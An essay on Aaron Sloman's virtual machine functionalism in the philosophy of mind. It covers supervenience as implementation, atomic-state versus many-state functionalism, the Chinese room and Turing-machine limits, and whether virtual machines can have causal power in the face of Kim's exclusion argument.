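# Aaron Sloman's virtual machine functionalism and the causal power of virtual machines

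## What a running virtual machine is and how it depends on hardware

Virtual machine functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, holds that a mind is a set of processes running on a brain, much as a game of chess can run on a computer. It holds that these processes are real even though they cannot be fully described in the vocabulary of physics. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who joined the School of Computer Science at the University of Birmingham in 1991, developed the idea over about four decades. He and Ron Chrisley, a philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Sussex, named it in 2003.

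An early version of this idea appears in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, where Sloman (1978) pointed out that one program can run on computers with quite different parts. Either another program simulates the original computer on the new one, or a compiler translates the program into instructions that the new computer can carry out. What a computation does is therefore "markedly decoupled" from the physics of the computer underneath. A computer with a compiler installed is in effect a new machine, which can support a further one. Two processes can even each form part of the machinery beneath the other, as Sloman thought psychological and social processes do. He concluded that this refutes reductionism, the doctrine that the sciences of life and mind can be reduced to physics.

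Twenty years later, Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, tied the idea to supervenience, a concept philosophers already used for the relation between mind and brain. Engineers who build compilers and operating systems know how they run on hardware, and he proposed to extrapolate from that knowledge to minds. Sloman and Chrisley, in *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), applied the approach to conscious experience, and Chrisley and Sloman (2016) returned to the subject. Between those two papers, in lectures and papers mostly from 2009 to 2011, Sloman complained that philosophers used virtual machines every day but ignored them when writing about the mind.

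### Functionalism and supervenience

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily damage and tends to cause distress, a wish for relief and wincing. A creature with no neurons could be in pain if something inside it played that role. Behaviourism ties mental states to sensory inputs and behavioural outputs alone, while functionalism also counts the causal relations between mental states. Ned Block observes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that there could therefore be organisms that have mental states by the behaviourist's test but none by the functionalist's. Sloman is an unusual functionalist because he thinks a mind is in a great many states at once.

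If a mental state is a causal role, we need to explain how that role depends on the brain that fills it. Philosophers call dependence between levels supervenience, meaning that the higher level cannot change unless the lower level does. The idea goes back to G. E. Moore's work on ethics, and Donald Davidson applied it to the mind in his 1970 essay "Mental Events". Sloman (2009), in *Virtual Machines and the Metaphysics of Science*, quotes Davidson's claim that no two events can be "alike in all physical respects but differing in some mental respects". On this view, an object also cannot change mentally without changing physically. The dependence runs only one way, so a brain may change in countless physical respects while its owner's thoughts stay the same.

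Davidson's formula rules out mental differences without physical differences, but it doesn't explain why they never occur, and a person could accept it without knowing how brains produce thoughts. When engineers say that a computer implements an operating system, they can explain, component by component, how it does so. Sloman proposes that supervenience, which philosophers discuss, is the same relation as implementation, which engineers know how to create.

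### Machines, physical and virtual

Sloman uses "machine" broadly, to mean any complex, enduring thing whose parts interact causally with one another and with things outside it. It need not have been designed, so clouds, tornadoes and bacteria count as well as clocks. A *physical machine* is one whose structure and workings we can fully describe with the concepts of the physical sciences and mathematics. A *virtual machine* also has interacting parts, but fully describing what they do requires concepts that we cannot define in physical terms, such as "threat", "winning", "checking spelling", "promise" and "poverty". By this standard, anyone who thinks that ignorance can cause poverty already believes in social and economic virtual machines.

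In the 2009 lecture, Sloman took the indefinability as obvious and did not argue for it. Spelling errors show what he had in mind. A misspelled word may exist as charges in a memory chip or as ink on paper, but it is misspelled because of a convention among people who write the language, and a complete inventory of the charges would not include that convention. Sloman (2011), in *Evolution*, makes the point with a document open in a text editor. Whether he ran the editor on his computer at home or on another at his university, the same description of what happened to the document when he inserted a character would be correct. Someone who opened either computer and probed it with the best instruments available would find no words, pages or spelling errors.

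Sloman (2000), in *Supervenience, Implementation and Virtual Machines*, a lecture he rewrote in 2007, explains how people come to understand these concepts by comparing them with "gene" and "electron". Those words get most of their meaning from their place in a theory, and a little more from experiments that connect the theory with observation, rather than from definitions in terms of observable things. "Pawn" and "capture" likewise get their meaning from the rules that relate them.

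What counts as physical under this definition changes as physics changes, a weakness Sloman admits. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2011), in *Introduction*, raises a different problem. He notes that "non-physical" turns out to mean only "not definable in physical terms", for the familiar reason that very different hardware can support the same higher-level state. He adds that scientists seldom reduce one theory to another by defining its terms and deriving its laws. They show how the organised parts of a system produce the behaviour of the whole, and neuroscientists do this every day without translating anything into the language of physics. A virtual machine could therefore be non-physical in Sloman's sense and still have a thoroughly reductive explanation. This seems right. It doesn't undermine the definition, but it greatly weakens the 1978 claim that computing had refuted reductionism.

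### Three things that go by one name

Sloman concedes that the word "virtual" is unfortunate because it suggests something unreal. Phrases such as "the Java virtual machine" cause worse confusion because they have two meanings. A programmer may mean an abstract specification of the machine's instructions and what each must do. This specification is a mathematical object, so people can prove theorems about it, but it cannot make anything happen. The programmer may also mean something running on a particular laptop, taking up memory and sending characters to the screen. Sloman calls this a *running virtual machine*, and it is the only kind that matters to his theory of mind.

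So there are three things to keep apart:

- the mathematical model, which does nothing;
- the physical machine, with its transistors and currents;
- the running virtual machine, a set of interacting processes at work in the physical machine, which people describe in terms of files, moves or messages.

A program is a static text or stored pattern of bits that exists whether or not anyone runs it, so it is also different from a running virtual machine. Someone who opens the same word processor twice has one program and two running virtual machines, and one can crash without harming the other. Sloman dislikes the old slogan that the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer, because minds, unlike programs, are active.

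A running machine can also differ from its model. An engineer may prove that a program will never need more than a certain amount of memory, but the proof is about the model, and it holds for the running machine only if that machine has the structure the model describes. Sloman mentions an Intel processor with a bug in its firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. Theorems about the intended design were true, but the machines still malfunctioned. Astronomers found the same kind of mismatch when planets did not move quite as Newton's equations required.

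In 2002 the computer scientist Yorick Wilks objected to Daniel Dennett's earlier use of virtual machines as a model of consciousness. Wilks argued that a virtual machine is just software being executed and depends on hardware states as much as any other software does, so the term adds nothing. Miłkowski quotes the objection against Sloman and doubts that it has an easy answer. It does little damage to Sloman's definition, however, because he counts spelling checkers and chess programs as virtual machines, and so uses the term for the execution of any software with interacting parts. Wilks's remark does show that the word "virtual" cannot support any part of the argument about minds.

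### What implementation requires

Sloman offers a definition of implementation that he labels a first draft. Phenomena of one type, X, are fully implemented in phenomena of another type, Y, if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Nothing of type X can exist without some entities and processes of type Y.
2. Certain entities and processes of type Y are sufficient for the X phenomena to exist.

For a chess program, the first condition means that there is no game without some sort of hardware. The second means that once the right hardware is doing the right things, the game needs no additional ingredient such as a "computational spirit". The particular hardware is not necessary, because another computer could run the game, and an engineer can even replace some parts during the game.

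It is difficult to say in what sense the hardware is sufficient for the running virtual machine. It is sufficient only while the power stays on, the transistors work, no intruder tampers with the operating system, and other conditions hold that nobody could list in full. The sufficiency does not follow from logic alone, because the words "pawn" and "capture" do not appear in a physical description and no definition links them to it. Yet Sloman denies that it is a brute correlation that an observer might record without understanding, because the designers know why the electrical currents produce the chess game.

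His Birmingham collaborator Matthias Scheutz suggested closing the gap by starting with a mathematical description of the physical machine, removing detail until only an abstract structure remains, and showing that this structure matches the rules of chess. Scheutz (2014), in *Virtual Machines*, treats the mind-body problem as one instance of the general question of how a virtual machine can run on another machine. Sloman accepts the method for chess, where the rules define the whole subject, but thinks it fails for minds. Beliefs and intentions belong to a theory of something that already exists, and their character depends partly on causal links with the surrounding world. This is a considerable concession, because people wrote the rules in the case where everyone can see how the lower level suffices for the higher.

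### Five kinds of supervenience

Philosophers usually discuss supervenience as a relation between properties. Sloman thinks that this lumps together several different relations, and distinguishes five.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | A gas has a certain temperature because its molecules have a certain average kinetic energy. |
| Pattern | Diagonal rows appear in a rectangular array of dots. |
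| Part-whole | A rock's centre of mass depends on the masses and positions of its parts. |
| Mathematical | Arithmetic can model Euclidean geometry by means of coordinates. |
| Mechanism | A running operating system depends on the computer's hardware. |

Sloman places the mind in the bottom row because it is a collection of thoughts, desires, intentions and emotions that last for different lengths of time, change, and act on one another, whereas a temperature is one property of one thing. The whole working collection depends on the brain. He therefore restates Davidson's principle for whole systems: one working ontology (a set of things, events and processes with their relations and interactions) supervenes on another if the first cannot change without some change in the second. The supervenience of a single property is then a very simple special case.

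A defender of Davidson could reply that the old formula already covers this if we treat everything going on in a mind at a given moment as a single property, the mind's total state, which supervenes on the total state of the brain. The reply is logically sound, but it leaves out which parts the mind has and how they affect one another. An engineer would need that information to build or repair the mind.

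### A list that stays the same while the hardware changes

Sloman's example is a chess program whose game continues undisturbed while the computer's memory management moves it from place to place. The mechanics are easier to follow in a smaller part of such a program, such as a list of three candidate moves: a knight move, a pawn move and a bishop move, in that order.

Programmers often store a list as a chain of cells. Each cell takes up two neighbouring locations in memory. One holds a code for the move and the other holds a link, the address of the next cell.

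1. The program builds the list. The knight's cell happens to be at address 1000 and its link is 5040. The pawn's cell is at 5040, with the link 2210. The bishop's cell is at 2210, with a zero to mark the end.
2. Memory fills up with the remains of old calculations, and a garbage collector runs. This is a routine that preserves data still in use and frees the rest. It copies the three cells to addresses 8000, 8002 and 8004, rewrites the links to fit, and updates the program's record of where the list begins. Every cell is now somewhere else. The list still runs knight, pawn, bishop.
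3. The operating system needs room, so it copies that block of memory to a disk and later brings it back to a different part of the memory chips. The addresses do not change this time, because the system keeps a table that matches addresses to places in the chips, and it simply updates the table. For a while the list existed as magnetised patches on a disk. It was the same list.
4. The program rejects the pawn move. To remove it, the program changes the knight's link from 8002 to 8004, which in binary means flipping two digits. The list now has two entries, and the bishop move has gone from third place to second, although nothing whatever has happened to the bishop's cell.

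Steps 2 and 3 involve a lot of physical change but leave the list unchanged, while step 4 changes the list's structure with hardly any physical change. Supervenience holds throughout, since the list never changes without some change in the hardware, but the sizes of the changes at the two levels are unrelated. The changes are also not synchronized. Sloman objects to the diagrams in which philosophers draw a row of physical states with a mental state above each one, because they suggest that the levels advance together.

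The parts of a virtual machine need not match the parts of the hardware either. After step 4 the pawn's cell is still at 8002 with its contents intact, but it is no longer part of the list. Only its connection to other cells had made it a part. Two lists that end in the same moves can share the cells at the end. A virtual machine can even have more components than the physical machine beneath it. Sloman's example is the sparse array, a table in which nearly every entry is zero and the program stores only the exceptions. The program can look up the entry in row 700,000 and correctly get zero, though no location in memory is set aside for that entry. But if some part of a virtual machine can be in any of *N* different states, the hardware must normally be capable of at least *N* different states too.

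The example shows only that the list is not a particular piece of hardware and that no fixed type of physical arrangement corresponds to it. Someone can accept all four steps and still hold that the list is, at each moment, just the physical arrangement that implements it at that moment. Sloman rejects that view too, but he needs further arguments about what virtual machines can cause.

Engineers can explain why the list survives because they wrote the garbage collector and the address table. Sloman conjectures that virtual machinery, probably in several layers, evolved in brains to solve the same problems long before engineers faced them. He acknowledges that the mechanisms that would do the garbage collector's work in an animal are "not yet identified or understood".

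## One mental state at a time, or many: atomic state and virtual machine functionalism

In 1996 Ned Block summarised functionalism by comparing a mind with an automaton, an idealised machine that moves between a fixed set of states as inputs arrive. Each state of an automaton is defined entirely by how it relates to inputs, outputs and the other states. Likewise, in Block's summary, a pain is nothing more than its tendencies to make you cry out, distract you, set you wondering whether you are ill, and so on. Sloman and Chrisley pointed out in 2003 that this summary can be read in two ways, because it doesn't specify how many states a mind can be in at once.

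### The two readings

Suppose the answer is one. Sloman and Chrisley call the resulting view *atomic state functionalism*. An individual is always in a single, indivisible mental state, and a transition rule defines each state completely:

current state + input → next state + output

A machine needs only two states to tell whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It starts in state A. If it receives a 1 in state A, it prints "odd" and goes into state B. If it receives a 1 in state B, it prints "even" and goes back to A. These rules completely define both states. Hilary Putnam, who introduced this kind of functionalism in the 1960s, came to prefer rules that give only the probability of each next state and output, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains. With either kind of rule, the machine is in only one state at a time.

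On the other reading, which Sloman and Chrisley favour and call *virtual machine functionalism*, a mind is in many states at once. It has enduring sub-systems, and the state of one can change while the others stay as they are. What makes a sub-state S the state it is, on this view, is a large set of conditional statements of roughly this form:

- If the system is in sub-state S, and at the same time in certain other sub-states,
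- and if the sub-system to which S belongs receives particular inputs from other sub-systems or from the environment,
- then S will cause particular outputs to go to other sub-systems, and perhaps to the environment, and will give way to a new sub-state.

Sloman and Chrisley give the example of a pain that distracts a person, causes worry and then subsides. A pain can distract someone only if it interferes with something else, such as adding up a bill. The worry about illness is another state, which may outlast the pain. Block's own summary therefore makes much better sense if a person can be in several mental states at once, since a single atomic state would have no other state to interfere with.

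In his 2009 lecture Sloman added that the set of sub-systems need not be fixed. Some run for a while and stop, others start new ones, and some may change continuously while others jump from state to state. He complained that many designers of intelligent machines assume a repeating loop of sensing, then thinking, then acting. People see, walk, think and talk at the same time, and brains have separate machinery for many of these jobs.

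### Could one large automaton do the same?

If a mind has ten sub-systems, each with ten possible states, there are 100 sub-states to describe. But a global state combines one sub-state from every sub-system, so there are ten billion global states. If one of the 100 sub-states is a pain, it occurs in a billion of the global states. Atomic state functionalism treats these as a billion different mental states and does not count the pain they share as a separate state.

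The number of rules grows in the same way. If the next state of each sub-system depends on its own state and those of two others, its table needs 10³ = 1,000 lines. The ten tables together need 10,000 lines, while a single table for the whole system needs ten billion, even without counting inputs.

A critic can reply that this is only a difference in how the system is described. As long as the sub-systems are finite and change in step, a single automaton with ten billion states can go through the same sequence and give the same output to every input. Anyone could work out its table from the ten small ones. Virtual machine functionalists can't defend their view by pointing to anything the whole system does, because the large automaton does it too.

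They can point to the parts. Suppose two lamps both switch on or off every second. The pair has four global states, which form two loops. One loop alternates between both lamps on and both off, and the other alternates between the two states in which only one lamp is on. In another pair, the first lamp switches every second and the second never changes. This pair also has four global states in two loops of two. Without labels on the states, the tables of which global state follows which are identical for the two pairs. But if someone jams the first lamp's switch, the second lamp keeps flashing in the first pair, while nothing flashes in the other. The global table leaves out which parts there are and what would happen if one of them changed.

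Defenders of this reply must accept that two systems with exactly the same behaviour might differ mentally. Functionalists already accept this, which is what separates them from behaviourists. Chris Eliasmith makes a related argument in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, concluding that the equivalence between computing machines is not the kind that functionalism needs.

Anyone who builds the large automaton must store its current state in hardware, perhaps as a ten-digit number, and it is still unclear whether those ten digits are the ten sub-systems after all. Each digit is a separate piece of hardware that could have been different, but a single look-up mechanism reads all ten and replaces them together.

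David Chalmers treated this matter exactly in 1996, seven years before Sloman and Chrisley's paper. Putnam had argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, because anybody can label the object's successive physical states with the automaton's states. Chalmers answered with *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of elements. A rule gives each element's next value from the current list and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each element corresponds to a distinct part of the system and the transitions would hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. To implement an automaton with ten elements of ten values each, a rock would need ten separate parts of which ten billion conditional statements were true, and no labelling can provide that.

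Chalmers's automata have most of what Sloman and Chrisley wanted, but their list of elements is fixed and all the elements change in step, while sub-systems in a virtual machine may come and go and run at their own speeds. Sloman and Chrisley's picture is closer to real computers, and probably to brains, but Chalmers's is more precise about what counts as having a part. A virtual machine functionalist who wants to answer the question about the ten digits would benefit from using his account of parts.

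The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software*, doubts that this kind of organisation is enough for a mind. Chalmers holds that mental properties depend only on the pattern of interaction among parts, whatever the parts are made of. Piccinini objects that a pattern detailed enough to determine what causes a system's behaviour will also capture the causal side of digestion and combustion, so it will not explain what is special about minds. If the pattern leaves out enough to exclude digestion, there is no reason to expect it to capture everything mental. Anyone who thinks that organisation alone makes a mind faces this problem, and adding more sub-systems does not remove it.

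### How much of this was new?

Block himself had recognised the problem with atomic states long before 1996. In 1972 he and Jerry Fodor objected to Putnam's functionalism because behaviour often results from several psychological states acting together, whereas an automaton can be in only one state of its table at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this feature of machine tables is why most functionalists switched to a method that David Lewis published the same year.

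Lewis starts with a theory about mental states, which may come from common sense or from psychology. A tiny example is the theory that bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, a desire for relief and wincing. He then replaces each mental term with a variable and says that there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z* and wincing. Someone is in pain if they are in a state that has the causes and effects of *x*. The states *x*, *y* and *z* can occur together, and the theory would make little sense if they couldn't.

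So coexisting mental states were standard in functionalism three decades before Sloman and Chrisley gave them a name. Their criticism is fair against Putnam's view of 1967 but not against most of what followed. Later philosophers also came close to the rest of their position. Piccinini counts both the states and the components that bear them as part of a system's functional organisation. Maley and Piccinini, in *Get the Latest Upgrade*, complain that most critics of functionalism have attacked out-of-date versions of it. Chrisley and Sloman restate their view in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia* (2016), and in a footnote they call Maley and Piccinini's work "closely related".

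Virtual machine functionalism restored the reference to machines that Lewis's method had dropped. In *We should only look for the Computational Mind...* (2024), the cognitive scientist Dean Petters and the computer scientist Achim Jung observe that functionalists gave up a computational theory for one that did not mention machines. They consider this an overreaction, because other kinds of computation allow many states at once. Lewis's method also gives no guidance about which sub-systems a mind has, how they start and stop, or how fast each one runs. His examples tie mental states to stimulation and behaviour at the edges of the system, a tie that Sloman and Chrisley were prepared to give up for some states.

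### Processes that never reach the surface

Sloman and Chrisley distinguish two versions of their view. In the *restricted* version, every sub-state must be able to affect what the whole system does, even if only through a long chain of other sub-states. The *unrestricted* version drops this requirement and allows *decoupled processes*, which have no effect, or almost none, on the system's outputs.

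For example, a program can play chess with itself, with one part choosing White's moves and another choosing Black's, while nothing appears on the screen. White's bishop threatens Black's queen, and the threat causes Black to move the queen. Apart from a little heat and some lost processing time, the computer behaves as if no game were going on.

Sloman explains how a disconnected sub-system could evolve, even though a brain uses a lot of energy and natural selection should remove parts that contribute nothing. A problem-solving sub-system might run for long periods without any connection to the senses or muscles and only occasionally pass a result to the rest of the mind. Those results could be useful enough to outweigh the energy used in between. This accounts well for temporary decoupling, but a process that never delivered anything would need a different explanation, perhaps that it is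 a low-energy by-product of machinery that is useful for something else.

Decoupled processes are also difficult to detect. Psychologists usually present a stimulus and record a response, but a decoupled process affects no response. Asking the subject may not help, because, as Sloman notes, the channels that produce speech and movement may carry too little information to report what is happening inside. An experimenter who opened the machine would find electrical activity but would have to work out, without the designer's help, that the machine was playing chess. These difficulties also make it very hard to refute a claim that brains contain such processes. Sloman's argument shows only that they are possible.

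A state with no effect on behaviour can still have a causal role. In the chess program, the threat to the queen clearly causes a move, so it has effects as well as causes and is not epiphenomenal. It is less clear whether a purely internal role is enough to settle which state it is. A war game could have exactly the rules of chess under other names. A decoupled program that plays chess with itself would fit the description of the war game equally well, since it has no on-screen board or remarks to an opponent that would favour either description. If beliefs depend partly on links with the surrounding world, as Sloman accepts, a wholly decoupled belief would need to get its content from earlier links, or from links between neighbouring states and the world. The unrestricted version is coherent, but it can't rely on internal causal roles alone.

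### Concurrency and the Chinese room

Critics have long complained that functionalism is too permissive, because all sorts of peculiar things could go through the right transitions. Virtual machine functionalism is harder to satisfy because it requires a mind to have many parts that exist together and act on one another, and the right conditional statements must be true of each part. This rules out many things that would satisfy atomic state functionalism, and it provides a reply to a famous argument by John Searle.

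In 1980 Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. The people outside see their symbols as questions about a story and his replies as sensible answers. Searle still understands none of the Chinese, and he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He based the example on Roger Schank's program for answering questions about stories, but he held that the argument applied to every program.

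The reply from concurrency is that virtual machine functionalism requires coexisting sub-systems that monitor, interrupt and modify one another, and the Chinese room has none because Searle follows one rule at a time. The theory therefore does not imply that the room understands Chinese, so the room's failure to understand is not evidence against the theory.

Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, develop this by changing the room. They point out that Searle's original resembles 1950s computing, when an operator loaded a program and all its data at the start and waited for a printout. In their version, new messages interrupt Searle unexpectedly, and he runs many sub-programs in parallel under a master program like an operating system. He must stay with his main task but drop it when something urgent comes up, as an animal must when it glimpses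 a tiger. He can also keep notes, and incoming messages can change his rules. Petters and Jung argue that results about Searle's simple room don't automatically carry over to such cases, but they concede that the extra messages may mean no more to Searle than the original ones did.

I think the reply from concurrency is weaker than it looks.

A computer with a single processor also carries out one instruction at a time, and it runs many programs by switching rapidly between them. Sloman counts these as interacting virtual machines, partly because an inactive process stays in memory and can affect the active ones. Searle could switch between rule books in the same way and keep the unfinished work on paper. If switching lets the computer run interacting virtual machines, it seems the room could run them too.

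Searle could also add more people, so requiring concurrency rules out his room as he first described it but does not weaken the intuition behind it. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* imagines the population of China, a billion people with two-way radios, jointly controlling an artificial body. Satellites show everyone a single letter that stands for the current state of the whole system, so the example is an atomic state machine despite the number of people. But the billion people could instead be divided into teams that each run their own sub-system and signal to one another. This arrangement has real concurrency, and anyone who doubted that the original nation had a mind will probably doubt that this one does too.

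### Can every virtual machine run on a Turing machine?

Searle could generalise from one program to all of them because many people believe that a Turing machine can do whatever any computer can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Sloman denies that every virtual machine could run on a universal Turing machine.

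In his example, one Turing machine writes an endless series of 0s and another an endless series of 1s, and together they produce a single sequence. If they run at the same speed, the result is 010101 and so on. If the first runs twice as fast, it is 001001001. A single Turing machine could produce either. But if a Geiger counter, which responds to radioactive decay, varies their relative speeds at random, they can produce a sequence that no Turing machine could generate. There are only as many Turing machine programs as whole numbers, because each program is finite and we can list them all. There are far more infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so nearly all of them have no program that generates them.

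In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan attribute the apparent extra power of concurrent machines in this example to their timing rather than to concurrency itself. They consider two machines that write on a shared tape, and thank Sloman for the idea. For each machine they define a timing function, Δ(*n*), the number of moments between its *n*th operation and the next. If a Turing machine can compute both timing functions, a universal machine can work out when every operation happens and therefore which digit comes next, even if the two machines are badly out of step. The pair can escape simulation only if at least one of the timing functions is uncomputable.

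The extra power in Sloman's example therefore comes from randomness. A single machine could get the same result by writing 0 or 1 according to whether the Geiger counter had clicked an even or odd number of times in the last second. Concurrency only lets the machines' speeds affect what they write. The source of the extra power is even clearer in Copeland and Sylvan's own example, where a machine receives the digits of an uncomputable number one by one through an input channel and doubles each digit. No isolated Turing machine could produce that series of results, but this machine can do so only because the uncomputable digits are supplied from outside.

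Petters and Jung treat concurrency and randomness as two separate items among seven ways in which real computing departs from Turing's model. The others include interaction with the world, real-time clocks and processes that never end. They maintain that none of the seven allows a machine to compute a function that a Turing machine cannot, although they do change the range of processes that people can describe and build. This claim is more modest than Sloman's and more useful for a theory of mind, because nobody has shown that thinking depends on uncomputable sequences.

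Sloman had a better reason for thinking that Turing machines are the wrong model, one that does not depend on a Geiger counter. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), he argued that the formal notion of computation is too general to explain minds, because many computations in this sense are abstract structures rather than processes, and a mind has to do things in time.

A virtual machine that could not run on an isolated Turing machine might still run on a laptop, because digital computers are physical machines with clocks, cameras and, in many cases, hardware that generates random numbers. Continuous processes are a more serious obstacle for digital computers. Sloman points out that if such a process contains feedback that magnifies tiny differences, a digital machine may be unable to approximate it even for a short time. In 1978 he had written that all modern digital computers were theoretically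 equivalent and, given enough storage, differed only in speed. By 2009 he thought that some virtual machines might need special-purpose hardware. Chrisley and Sloman leave open whether current digital technology could support the visual and tactile experience of a future household robot, or whether this would require something else, such as partly chemical computation.

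## Can a virtual machine cause anything?

When a chess program moves its queen out of danger, people say it did so because a bishop was attacking the queen. Yet the transistors switched for purely electrical reasons, and their switching fully accounts for the new picture on the screen, so the attack seems to have caused nothing. Sloman claimed in 1998 that a virtual machine can have causal powers even if the physical machine beneath it is causally complete, meaning that physical causes fully account for everything that happens in it. If he is right about chess programs, decisions and pains may have causal powers in the same way.

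### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument against claims of this kind. Applied to the mind, it has three premises:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental events are not identical with physical events.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in rare coincidences, as when two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment.

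Suppose a decision to wave causes an arm to rise. By the first premise, something physical in the brain was already enough to raise the arm, and by the second, the decision is something else. The arm's rising would then have two sufficient causes every time anyone waved. The third premise rules this out, so the decision did not raise the arm.

Kim thought the decision could not cause even another mental event, such as a feeling of satisfaction. The satisfaction supervenes on a brain state, which is enough to produce it whatever came before. The decision could bring about the satisfaction only by bringing about that brain state, which already has a sufficient physical cause. Mental events would then be epiphenomenal, meaning that physical events would cause them but they would cause nothing. Kim used this result to press philosophers to give up the second premise.

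Sloman draws the argument as a row of physical events, P1, P2 and P3, with mental events M1, M2 and M3 above them. P1 causes both P2 and M1, P2 causes both P3 and M2, and so on. Causation runs only "along and upwards", so the mental events cause nothing. The same argument would imply that every event in a virtual machine is epiphenomenal.

### Sloman's answer

Sloman accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. In the lecture he rewrote in 2007, he argued that the mistake is to infer "any other cause would be redundant" from "physics determines every physical event".

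He argues that this step would rule out too much. If only the most fundamental physical causes are real, ice on a road never causes a crash and one billiard ball never moves another. Kim's reply was that a billiard ball does not compete with its particles as a cause, because its mass gives it powers that none of them has. A decision and the brain state beneath it do compete, he held, because they belong to the same person.

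In 2009 Sloman described a driver who skids on a bend and kills someone. The driver had been drinking, the road had iced over, the tyres were worn because he had chosen the later of two dates for the car's inspection, and he was hurrying home to help a neighbour. We accept all of these as causes, but each is only part of what was sufficient for the crash, so the example does not show that one event can have two sufficient causes.

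Sloman bases his main argument on the view that a causal claim depends on a set of conditionals, including counterfactual ones about what would have happened had something been different. Software engineers make enormous numbers of these conditionals true. A programmer may know, for instance, that the program would not have run out of memory if a certain number had stayed below ten. A structural match between the program and something else is not enough to make such conditionals true. A printed table could match every position in a chess game, but nothing happens in the table, so no conditional about what would have happened next is true of it.

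He also denies that the two causes are redundant in the way that members of a firing squad are. If one soldier doesn't fire, the other bullets are still enough. But when a program in a chemical plant decides to close a valve, nobody can remove the decision and leave the physical causes of the valve's closing in place, because removing the decision means changing the hardware. This weakens Kim's third premise, since it takes no coincidence for two causes to occur together if they cannot occur separately.

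### A queen, a bishop and two shadows

Suppose White's bishop attacks Black's queen from several squares away. A program playing Black looks four moves ahead, moves the queen to safety, records the queen's new square in memory and redraws the screen. We can ask what the program would have done if something had been different.

| Change | Does the queen still move away? |
|---|---|
| Bishops may move only one square at a time | No, because there is no threat |
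| The program values a queen below a pawn | Probably not |
| The rules forbid castling, but both kings have already moved | Yes |
| The operating system moves the record of the board to another part of memory | Yes |
| The program runs on a different make of processor | Yes |
| A fault changes the digits that record the bishop's square | Probably not |

The fault in the last row is a change to the hardware, but it affects the move because it puts the bishop on another square. The other hardware changes don't affect the threat, so the queen still moves. Someone who knew only electronics could work out each result separately, but would have no short way to say which hardware changes matter. The example depends on the program looking a fixed number of moves ahead. If it searched for a fixed time instead, it might find a different move on a faster processor.

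Shadows on a forest floor don't affect each other, though one may seem to chase another as branches sway in the wind. If someone makes one shadow vanish by shining a torch on it, the other moves just as before. In the chess program, by contrast, removing the bishop from the board affects the queen, which then stays where it is.

### Where this answer falls short

Sloman is right that arrow diagrams hide the complicated, shifting correspondence between a virtual machine and its hardware, but Kim's argument does not depend on a neat diagram. P1 can be the computer's entire physical state, which is sufficient for everything going on in the chess game and, together with any inputs, for the computer's next state. The argument requires only supervenience and sufficient physical causes, and Sloman accepts both.

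One event can fit two descriptions even if nobody can translate one into the other. Davidson, for example, believed that every mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect the mental and physical descriptions. So the fact that nobody can define "threat" in the vocabulary of electronics does not prove that there are two causes.

Sloman has other arguments for the second premise. Identity is symmetrical, but a chess game does not implement the hardware that implements it. A pawn in the program also has no mass or electrical resistance, unlike the hardware. Yet in the same lecture he says that whether virtual things are identical with what implements them is not a factual question, because identity is partly a matter of convenience. If that is right, Kim's second premise is not a factual claim about virtual machines, and the exclusion argument lacks a premise it needs. Sloman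 does not make this reply, which would be hard to reconcile with his own arguments against identity.

The most serious problem is that counterfactual dependence can hold between two effects of a common cause. When air pressure falls, the reading on a barometer drops and a storm follows. It seems true that if the reading had not dropped, there would have been no storm, because the pressure would have stayed high. The forest shadows also pass this test, because if the first had not moved, the air would have been still and the second would not have moved either. In the diagram, P1 is a common cause of M1 and P2. Someone who thinks the threat to the queen is epiphenomenal can therefore agree with every row of the table.

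In 2007 Sloman wrote on a slide that his account would remain incomplete until there was a good analysis of conditionals, and he marked the slide "To be completed". In 2009 he described his slides as "still in a mess", especially on causation.

### Changing one thing and watching another

The best reply available to Sloman comes from James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. Pushing a barometer's needle does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause storms. The torch example shows in the same way that the shadows are not causes. But removing the bishop from the program's board does change what the queen does, so on this account the bishop's presence is a cause.

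This intervention also changes the computer's memory, which has effects of its own. Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that a proper test would change only the bishop while holding the hardware fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. Woodward responded in 2015 by relaxing the condition so that an intervention on something may also change whatever that thing supervenes on. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, repeat Baumgartner's later complaint that nobody should relax the condition just to allow higher-level causes.

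The relaxed condition is less arbitrary than this suggests, because it makes an exception only where two things cannot be separated. It still excludes the barometer and the shadows, because a barometer reading does not supervene on the air pressure, and someone can change one without the other.

Interventionism can also show why the threat often explains the program's move better than the exact pattern of charges in memory does. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the redness matters more than the exact shade, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Likewise, the program would still have moved its queen if a different pattern of charges had recorded the same position.

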